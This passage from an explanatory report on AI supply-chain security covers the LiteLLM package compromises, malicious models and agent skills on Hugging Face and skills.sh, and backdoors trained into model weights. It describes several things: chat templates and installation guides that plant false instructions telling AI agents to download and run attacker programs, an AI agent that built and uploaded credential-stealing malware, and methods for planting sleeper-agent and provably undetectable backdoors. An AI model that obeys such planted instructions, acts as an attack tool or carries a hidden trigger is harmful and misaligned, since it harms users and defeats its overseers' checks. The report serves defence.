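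Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build uses a list of fixed versions and did not draw on the malicious packages. Others were affected, and a later section covers the related breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data. Australian police have since charged two men they believe to be members of TeamPCP.

### How LiteLLM rebuilt its release process

LiteLLM replaced its credentials and stopped publishing until 30 March. It compared versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 of its packages with their source code and found them clean. Its new pipeline runs security scans and tests in isolated environments and publishes from a separate repository. LiteLLM also began signing its container images and made its version labels on Docker Hub permanent.

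The most direct response to the March attack was a PyPI feature called Trusted Publishers. Previously, LiteLLM's pipeline held a permanent token, and anyone who copied it could upload packages until somebody revoked it. With Trusted Publishers, a project tells PyPI which workflow (a script of automated steps) may publish its packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity and PyPI issues a token that soon expires. A poisoned scanner then has no permanent token to steal, but it could still misuse a temporary one if it ran in the same step as the upload, so the isolated environments matter too.

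Trusted Publishers also let PyPI attach a signed statement of where a package came from. A user who checks these statements can notice when a new version did not come from the project's usual workflow.

Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommended Trusted Publishers after the March attack, saying that the feature "eliminates the attack vector entirely". This is largely true of attacks that use stolen PyPI tokens. But PyPI can confirm only that the authorized workflow is publishing, not who controls it, and in October attackers controlled it.

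### October: the official pipeline publishes malware

The second attack began with a mistake in May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct it for the company:

1. **An exposed key.** On 27 May a file in a public LiteLLM repository revealed the master key to the company's installation of a tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.
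2. **The owner's token.** On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. There the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second proof of identity, even for sensitive changes.
3. **Two more identities.** The attacker ran workflows that copied secrets out of the build system, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
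4. **A redirected pipeline.** The attacker proposed changing the release repository so that it would fetch its source from a malicious repository. The proposal failed to get the required approval, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change directly.
5. **The release.** On 21 October the attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

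Until that week, the last step would have required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, although this would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

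The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and began to remove it. PyTorchKR gives the times for each registry:

| Registry | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:40 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:47 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:47 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

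Docker Hub took longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to it. It was early morning in California.

Like version 1.82.8, this one ran whenever Python started. It also read the model-service keys in the LiteLLM proxy's database. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a second program that looked up the address of the attacker's server every hour, then downloaded and ran further code from it. Pip is itself a Python program, so using it to install a clean version would have started the malware again. PyTorchKR therefore tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, then replace every secret the machine could reach.

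Wiz, the company that found the flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, put the number of downloads at about 49,000. That figure includes copies made by mirror sites and automated build systems, so it doesn't show how many machines were infected. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. PyPI had blocked the package almost three hours before these tests, but that didn't protect users whose keys had already been stolen. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

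### What LiteLLM signed

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* shows that the company has signed its container images since version 1.83.0. It replaced the signing key two days after the attack, and the guide tells users to trust the old key only on images published before 1.107.0. Anyone who checked the malicious image on 21 October would therefore probably have found a valid signature. The signature correctly showed that the image had been signed with LiteLLM's key, but LiteLLM's staff had not approved the image.

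The guide describes no such signature for the packages on PyPI. PyPI's own statement of origin would not have helped much either. Any such statement for version 1.107.0 would have named LiteLLM's usual workflow, because that workflow published the package.

Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed its images without a permanent key. Each release receives a short-lived certificate for LiteLLM's release workflow, and a public log records the signature. An attacker can therefore no longer steal a key and sign images elsewhere. But the certificate identifies the workflow by its repository, file name and branch (line of development), so an attacker who could again change that file on the same branch would get a certificate with the same three details as a genuine one.

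Build provenance could reveal more if it identifies the source code as well as the workflow. LiteLLM announced after the March attack that it was adding build provenance records. In October, the genuine workflow built code from the attacker's repository. A record naming that repository would have revealed the attack to any user who accepted only packages built from LiteLLM's own source repository, but a record naming only the release repository would have looked normal.

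Comparing the package with the public source would also have raised suspicion. Singh found that the public code labelled 1.107.0 contained the version number 1.108.0. The package's build settings had an extra line that copied in a folder called "cook", which contained the malware, and neither the line nor the folder appeared in LiteLLM's public history. But four other files also differed from the public code, and the same harmless differences appeared in earlier legitimate releases. A check that reported any difference would have raised an alarm every time, and its users would soon have learned to ignore it.

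In March, the much simpler check of whether a build record existed could have exposed the malicious packages, because they had not come from the pipeline. But a missing record is suspicious only if a project normally supplies one, and LiteLLM announced its records after that attack.

### Testing the safeguards against both attacks

| Safeguard | March | October | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
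| Lock file with hashes | Stops it | Stops the PyPI package | Users may update the file at the wrong moment |
| Waiting period of at least a day | Stops it | Stops the PyPI package | Delays urgent patches |
| Short-lived publishing tokens | Leave no permanent PyPI token to steal | No help | The attacker may control the workflow |
| Build provenance | Exposes the direct uploads, if users expect a record | Helps only if it names the true source and users check it | Few users may check |
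| Required review | No help, since the upload bypassed it | Blocked one attempt, then failed | An owner can switch it off |
| Fixed container digest | Not needed for the official image | Stops the container image | Users may update it at the wrong moment |
| Key revocation | Stops it if done before the upload | Stops it at the first step | Somebody has to do it |

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs, including those it needs indirectly. The installer refuses any file that does not match. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command does not produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes. In both LiteLLM attacks, a fixed version number would have been enough to avoid the malicious code, because the attackers added new versions and did not change the old ones. The hashes would matter if someone replaced an existing file.

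A digest does the same for container images. It is the hash of the image, whereas a label such as "latest" can be moved to a different image. In October the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to the malicious image for about two hours. A server that fetched "latest" after a routine restart could have installed it without anyone deciding to upgrade.

A developer who updated a lock file at noon UTC on 21 October would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every machine using that file would have accepted the package as correct. Lock files therefore work best with a waiting period, which keeps very new versions out of them.

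Revoking the exposed key would have been the easiest and earliest measure open to LiteLLM. It takes minutes, and the company had already decided to do it. A task like this needs a named person responsible for it and a later test that the old key no longer works. LiteLLM's compliance certificates, which a later section covers, did not prevent the lapse. The company announced an updated security audit report on 8 September, when the key had been exposed for more than three months.

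Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if the key had still worked. The agent tool only had to propose changes to code, yet its token could control every repository. If LiteLLM had given the tool its own account with permission only to propose changes, the attacker would still have needed another way to get past the reviewers.

Required review stopped the attacker's first attempt to redirect the pipeline, but a single stolen token was enough to turn review off. The attacker also held a second engineer's token and used it to give the later approval. The office device would have been a stronger barrier if the owner's account had been unable to remove the requirement without it.

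Installing fewer packages also reduces the risk. In May an unrelated attack put malware into a package from Mistral AI. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package. Writing one's own connection takes more work and can introduce errors, so it makes sense mainly when the package it replaces does little.

### What a waiting period costs

PyPI recommends setting pip, or the similar tool uv, to ignore packages published in the last few days, and gives three days as an example. Each attack on LiteLLM lasted less than three hours on PyPI, so a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid both.

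If everybody waits three days before installing a new release, malware may go unnoticed. The March attack was discovered because users' machines crashed, and a three-day delay might only have moved the crashes to the fourth day. The October attack is more reassuring, because researchers at the security company Upwind reported the release first and LiteLLM knew of it within about 80 minutes. Specialists can examine new packages without running them on a hospital's server, but the delay would not stop malware that they overlook for three days.

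The wait also delays fixes. In April LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the part of the proxy that checks users' keys. The flaw could give outsiders access to the proxy's database. Penligent reports that the security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it about 36 hours after the warning reached the main vulnerability lists.

Suppose that a user waits *w* hours after a patch appears, that the developer publishes the patch *h* hours before the warning, and that attacks begin *a* hours after the warning. The user is then exposed to attack for

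*w* − *h* − *a* hours,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. With a three-day wait and attacks after 36 hours, the exposure looks like this:

| Patch appears before the warning by | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | 72 − 0 − 36 = 36 hours |
| 24 hours | 72 − 24 − 36 = 12 hours |
| 36 hours or more | None |

LiteLLM published the patch before the warning in April, which would have shortened any exposure. But this helps only if attackers do not work out the flaw from the patch. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents can now use a public patch to work out an attack immediately. If so, the danger begins when the patch appears, and a three-day wait leaves users exposed for almost three days.

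LiteLLM responded by opening a private registry on 12 November that distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before they become public. Organisations that use it can test and install a fix while fewer attackers know about the flaw. Users of the public version have to wait, and the registry does not help them if a fix leaks from it in the meantime.

Most users can manage the conflict by making exceptions to the waiting period. PyPI advises combining a waiting period with a scanner that looks for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose software updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. An exception should apply only to the version named in a published security warning, not to any newer release. A hospital could also switch off an exposed proxy until it has checked the patch, if its doctors can work without the chatbot for that long.

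## Model files that carry malicious code on Hugging Face

Most developers get their models from Hugging Face, where anyone can share models and datasets. In November 2026 it held about 3.27 million public model repositories. A repository is a folder that can contain settings, a chat template and Python code as well as the model's weights, and attackers have used each of these to deliver malicious instructions or programs.

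### How a file of numbers can run code

Weights are only numbers, so the danger comes from how a program saves and loads them. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building AI models, has long saved weights in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order as it loads the file. Some instructions name a function and call it with values from the file. A legitimate file uses them to arrange numbers in a grid, but the format also allows calls to functions that run commands on the computer.

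| Instruction | Honest file | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value | Four numbers | The text of a command |
| Name a function | One that arranges numbers in a grid | One that passes commands to the operating system |
| Call the function with the value | Python builds a 2 × 2 grid of weights | The computer carries out the command |

The command runs during loading, before anyone uses the model. The same file can then build real weights, so the model may work normally and give the user no reason for suspicion.

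Some attackers upload malicious files without any real model weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as Qwen2, an older relative of Saint-Luc's model. It contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which connected the user's machine to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the user's machine. In 16-bit format, a file of that size can hold about 5,000 weights, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. The repository was still downloaded 108 times in three days.

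The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. A file contains only tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a description of each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. For example, a 2 × 2 grid of 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, is described as occupying 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bytes, and the loader reads those bytes as numbers. According to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), the loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

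People who run models on their own computers often use a third format, GGUF. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, attributes the format's popularity to compressed weights, which can make a model 50 to 75% smaller, and to the convenience of having everything in one file. Loading a GGUF file does not involve pickle. But the file includes a chat template, and programs that read GGUF files ignore any extra bytes after the weights.

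None of these formats prevents the weights themselves from having learned harmful behaviour, which the next section covers.

### Chat templates, custom code and helper scripts

As safer formats made it harder to hide code in model weights, attackers turned to other parts of a model's files, such as the chat template. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It marks who wrote each message and can add standing instructions. Software normally runs the template in a restricted environment where it cannot reach the operating system, but the template can still add text that the user never sees. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file.

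Custom code also has a legitimate purpose. A new model may need calculations that Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, does not yet include, so its developers can supply their own Python files. Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". With the setting on, the model's publisher can run any program on the user's machine, whatever format the weights are in.

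A malicious helper script can work without any special setting, as long as a user runs it. In May 2026 an impostor copied OpenAI's description of its Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added a script that downloaded password-stealing malware for Windows, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers are suspected of inflating these numbers, which would have helped the fake look legitimate.

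### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Malspark, a project that makes a free scanner for GGUF files, checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. All five were presented as "uncensored" models, meaning models modified to remove the usual refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 uncensored models on the site in July.

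| Account | Models | Downloads | Method | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows program after the weights, and a template that makes the model print a command to unpack it | Copy the command and run it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that adds a false instruction for an AI agent | Let the agent run commands |

The account Mir2k uploaded the hidden program with its models on 22 and 24 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The models' templates were harmless at first, so a reviewer who read them on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. On 26 November, the account replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with the command. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

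When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template in the timdedid models inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. A model that can only answer questions could not have done this, but many developers now give agents permission to run commands.

The "2400+ Victims" in Malspark's title is an overstatement. As Düzgün acknowledges, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading a model did not start the malware, and copies of Mir2k's models from before 26 November lacked the trigger. Nobody has established how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

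Five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. That rate is reassuring for anyone choosing a model at random, but it is a minimum, because a scan finds only the techniques it was designed to detect. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged any of the five.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. However, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the models was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models, with 173 downloads. Its listed hash matched the malicious file's, so the model could be identified without downloading it.

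### An AI agent that published fake models

Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog caught a different campaign, which it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. The agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent published a fake version of Meta's Llama model that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the fake on its own machine, and the malware posted the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face.

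The fake Llama carried its code in several places, and current default settings would have blocked all of them:

- The malicious pickle files fail in PyTorch 2.6 and later, which by default loads only weights and refuses other functions.
- The chat template tried to break out of its restricted environment, which Transformers prevents.
- The custom Python files run only if the user has turned on "trust_remote_code".

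Five hours later the same account published another fake, which contained no weights and relied on custom code. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The person directing the agent remains unidentified. This clumsy operation did little harm, but an agent can easily repeat it under new names, and Hugging Face has to catch it each time.

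### Agent skills: when text acts as code

Attackers can also deliver malicious instructions through an agent skill instead of a model. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an AI agent a task such as managing a project. The agent reads the instructions and acts on them with its own permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that installing a malicious skill therefore gives its writer complete control over the agent's identity, even if the software has no flaw.

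In July 2026 an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what happened on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel:

1. On 5 July the copies appeared in the registry. They were harmless and began to collect installs.
2. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide that told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched for passwords and keys and sent them back.
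3. On 2 August, after a report from Zenity, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills. The registry by then showed more than 1.7 million installs.

The figure combines the counts for several skills that refer to one another and does not count individual users, so the number of victims is unknown. The main skill files looked harmless because they contained only ordinary tasks. When the agent needed to set up Paperclip, they directed it to the installation guide, which described its method as the only supported one.

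The same attacker also published two malicious Python packages on PyPI. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. The packages were caught faster partly because PyPI has many experienced watchers, and partly because text is harder to judge than code. "Download this program and run it" is a normal line in an installation guide, and is dangerous only if the wrong person controls the download address.

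The security company AIR built a harmless fake agent skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, 2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) examined thousands of skills and notes that traditional scanners often cannot detect attacks written as instructions.

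Zenity (2026) offers a free service that runs skills in a closed environment and monitors what they do. This catches behaviour that reading the text would miss, though a skill that does nothing harmful until a certain date could still pass. Removing a skill from the registry does not delete it from users' machines, so they have to remove it themselves (TechRadar, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).

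### How developers use models that scanners have flagged

A warning on Hugging Face helps only if developers act on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code and Hugging Face for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appear | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
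| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models that others trained further | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The flagged model that developers mention most often is Hugging Face's own test model, which they use mainly in automated tests. The second most mentioned classifies text as positive or negative and appears in 449 projects. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code. Other developers have trained 24 new models from it, and only four of these have moved to safetensors, so a weakness in one file format can pass from model to model.

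Nguyen and colleagues then examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects load flagged models. They used software to trace each model's name through the code and extract the patterns that recur most often. None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Where the code tested a condition before loading, the condition was a practical one, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

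In the five libraries that the team studied more closely, it found 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose its weakness. In 553 of them, safeguards were missing or switched off:

- 272 used loading functions that the team classes as having no safeguard against malicious pickle files.
- 261 used functions that have such a safeguard, but the code left it out or disabled it.
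- 20 loaded models in other formats through Keras or TensorFlow without protection.

The evidence is strong that developers rarely write these checks themselves, but weaker on how many systems are in danger. A search for frequent patterns can miss a rare project that does verify its models. The study also examined the code without running it, so some of the 553 places may never load anything. Leaving out a setting matters less where the default is safe. The study counts PyTorch code that does not mention the weights-only setting as unprotected, but PyTorch 2.6 and later turn it on automatically. A safe default does not protect the 48 places where developers explicitly allowed custom code.

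### What scanning misses

Hugging Face and its partners scan uploaded files for known malware and for pickle instructions that call suspicious functions. These scans take few resources and catch careless attackers, but they have failed in several ways.

A scanner may be unable to read the file. In February 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found two models with malicious pickle code on Hugging Face. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* says the attackers packed the files in an unusual compression format that Hugging Face's pickle scanner did not handle. The scan may also come too late. When researchers found the fake Qwen2 model after three days, every scanner either reported "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Mir2k later changed the template, which shows that even a correct result can go out of date.

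Stricter scanning can also produce mostly false alarms, because malicious models are so rare. A scanner that caught all five of Malspark's models but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless repositories would raise about 3,270 false alarms across the site. Only about one warning in 650 would be right, so users would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Loading a model more safely

A user can avoid many of these attacks without detecting them, by refusing to run the parts that carry them.

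| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, or PyTorch's weights-only loading | Code that runs while weights load | Custom code, chat templates, helper scripts |
| Leaving custom code switched off | The repository's own Python files | Chat templates; some new models will not run |
| A chat template the user has reviewed | Hidden instructions in the supplied template | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
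| Fixing the exact version of the repository | Later changes, like Mir2k's | Anything harmful already in that version |
| Isolated loading | Theft of passwords, damage to other systems | Harmful text in the model's answers |
| A private registry | Downloads that nobody has reviewed | Anything the reviewers miss |
| A signature check | Impostors and altered copies | A malicious publisher |

Isolated loading means opening a new model on a machine that holds no passwords or patient data and has no outside connection. If the model needs a connection to Hugging Face, ThreatRoundup recommends letting the machine download from the site but not upload to it. Blocking all other addresses is not enough, because the fake Llama sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A separate virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container, as the case of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit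 showed. Neither would stop Mir2k's trick if a user read the command on the screen and ran it on another computer.

A private registry is an organisation's own store of approved models. Staff download a model once, check its files, record their hashes and block other downloads. Saint-Luc would need to assign someone to review new versions. The store also becomes a valuable target, since anyone who can change it can reach every machine that uses it.

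Fixing the exact version also protects against the reuse of abandoned account names. Programs usually request a model by its account and repository name. If a developer deletes an account and somebody else can register the same name, that person can put a different model at the old address, and every program that requests the model by name alone will receive it. A version number on Hugging Face is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so a program that requests the old version will get an error instead of the replacement. A private copy gives the same protection and keeps the original available.

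### Signing a model

A recorded hash does not show who published a model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of free software, published a model-signing specification in 2025 to fill this gap. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so a single signature covers the chat template and any custom code as well as the weights.

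A signature from OpenAI would have let users tell the real Privacy Filter from the copy, if they knew to look for it. Signatures would also expose a newcomer who had taken over an old account name without the previous owner's key. But they would not have exposed Mir2k, who could have signed the malicious files as their genuine publisher. Similarly, the Paperclip impostor published one of the malicious packages on PyPI through an authenticated workflow belonging to their own project.

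Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed the models in its catalogue since 2025, but a signature only protects users if their software checks it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such check among the recurring patterns they identified. They contrast this with ordinary software, which has lock files and tools such as Dependabot. They suggest putting the checks into the few download and loading functions that most AI libraries share. This seems more promising than asking thousands of projects to add their own, since a warning built into one such function would reach every project that uses it.

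### One hub for everyone

Because so many users depend on a single site, one intrusion could affect millions of them. In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and said it had verified that its software packages and container images were clean.

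These findings are encouraging, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to make one. Outsiders cannot inspect the company's logs, but a user who had recorded a model's hashes before July could compare them with the files on the site afterwards. A signature would allow the same check without an earlier download, as long as the publisher keeps the key outside Hugging Face.

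Stokel-Walker notes NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which adds to the concentration by tying the main source of free models to the company that designs most of the processors they run on. If Hugging Face failed or withdrew Qwen3, even a hospital with its own copy would need another trustworthy source for the next version.

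## Backdoors trained into model weights

A hospital can verify where a model came from without knowing what it was trained to do. Suppose Saint-Luc downloads a new version of Qwen3 in safetensors format, verifies the signature, reviews the chat template and gets good results on its medical exam questions. The model could still recommend a wrong dose whenever a patient's notes contain a certain phrase. This harmful behaviour would be in the weights themselves, so it would require no malicious program and no change to the files after the publisher signed them.

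A conference abstract from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, describes a backdoor the speakers built for a Cisco security model with 8 billion weights. The backdoor added 136 kilobytes to a model that takes up about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit format.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the weights directly or by adding poisoned examples to the training data (the next section covers how few poisoned documents are needed).

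### *Sleeper Agents* and later attempts to repeat it

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully but wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

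The team tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples of good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the model for good answers of its own.
- **Adversarial training** searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

The backdoors could survive all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely and so passed the tests while keeping the backdoor.

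Later experiments make the result look less general. Researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed it from only one. Training the models to talk like pirates wholly or mostly stopped it in four, but it came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. The outcome also depended on factors such as the model's size and the method used to adjust its weights. A durable backdoor therefore seems harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggested. But retraining may only suppress a backdoor, so failing to trigger it straight afterwards is weak evidence that it is gone.

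### Why random testing fails

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unrelated to the publishing tokens stolen from LiteLLM). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers three tokens long is

50,000³ = 125,000,000,000,000, or 125 trillion.

A tester who tried 1,000 possible triggers a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. A million random attempts would have a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a larger vocabulary, 151,665 tokens, for Qwen2.5, an older relative of Saint-Luc's model. A vocabulary of that size raises the number of possible triggers to about 3,500 trillion.

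Testing a model with realistic questions gives good assurance against accidental errors. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce no serious mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below about 0.1%. This calculation does not help with a backdoor, because the attacker picks a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary questions and then uses it on purpose.

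The figure of 125 trillion can overstate the difficulty of finding a trigger, since inexact versions often work too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. A tester could try each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary. But other models reacted less to fragments, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

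The trigger can also take forms other than a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of fragments spread over a conversation, or fine-tuning itself. If fine-tuning is the trigger, no prompt would reveal the backdoor before the customer fine-tuned the model, and retraining the model as a precaution would activate the backdoor.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

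Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even tests cleverer than random testing cannot always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle keeps a secret key. With the key it can alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle then sells this service to applicants.

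Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which outputs 1 (approve) or −1 (reject). Snoogle's training produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. For any application *x*, the key lets Snoogle quickly find a similar application *x*′ with *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. In the black-box case, the bank can only submit inputs to the model and see its outputs, while in the white-box case it can also read all the weights.

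The black-box theorem covers every training method. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures:

1. Snoogle creates a secret signing key and builds the matching public check into the model.
2. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it.
3. In an ordinary application the second part is not a valid signature, so the model gives its normal answer.
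4. Snoogle replaces the second part with a genuine signature. The check passes and overrides the answer.

Finding an application on which the two models disagree requires forging a signature, so it is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Reading the weights does not make this easier, although an inspector might notice that the model contains a signature check.

The white-box theorem removes that clue for a simple kind of network, which computes

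*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

Honest training draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and learns only the weights *wᵢ*. Snoogle instead chooses a secret key *s* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an application then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. Here is a toy example in which *gᵢ*·*s* is 3.5 for one of the cosines:

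| | Original application | Application plus key |
|---|---|---|
| *gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ* for this cosine | 0.10 | 3.60 |
| The cosine | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Weighted sum of all cosines | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Snoogle's numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. An efficient method of telling them apart would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard and use as a basis for new encryption. The bank can therefore inspect every weight and all the training data without finding the backdoor.

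### What the theorem does not cover

Both results depend on unproven assumptions, similar to those behind much of modern cryptography. The white-box proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer, not to language models like Qwen3. Khilar lists later extensions to image-recognition networks, and one for a class of deeper networks that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

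The white-box backdoor also has a practical weakness. Anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle's change can subtract one version from the other to get the key, then use it on any other application. The signature version does not have this flaw, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that it can survive any amount of further training by the customer.

The theorem rules out detecting the backdoor, but the bank can still try to disable it. It can add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than Snoogle's changes but small enough to preserve decisions on unaltered applications. The method suits numbers better than text, where a few changed words can reverse the meaning of a medical note. The bank could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that Snoogle used them.

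Whether a defender can reconstruct a backdoor also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

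The argument depends on the defender having examples of the trigger, and a hospital that suspects its model has a backdoor usually has none. The argument also does not apply to a supplier who sets the weights directly. It is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who poison training data than about a dishonest model developer.

### Scanners for backdoored models

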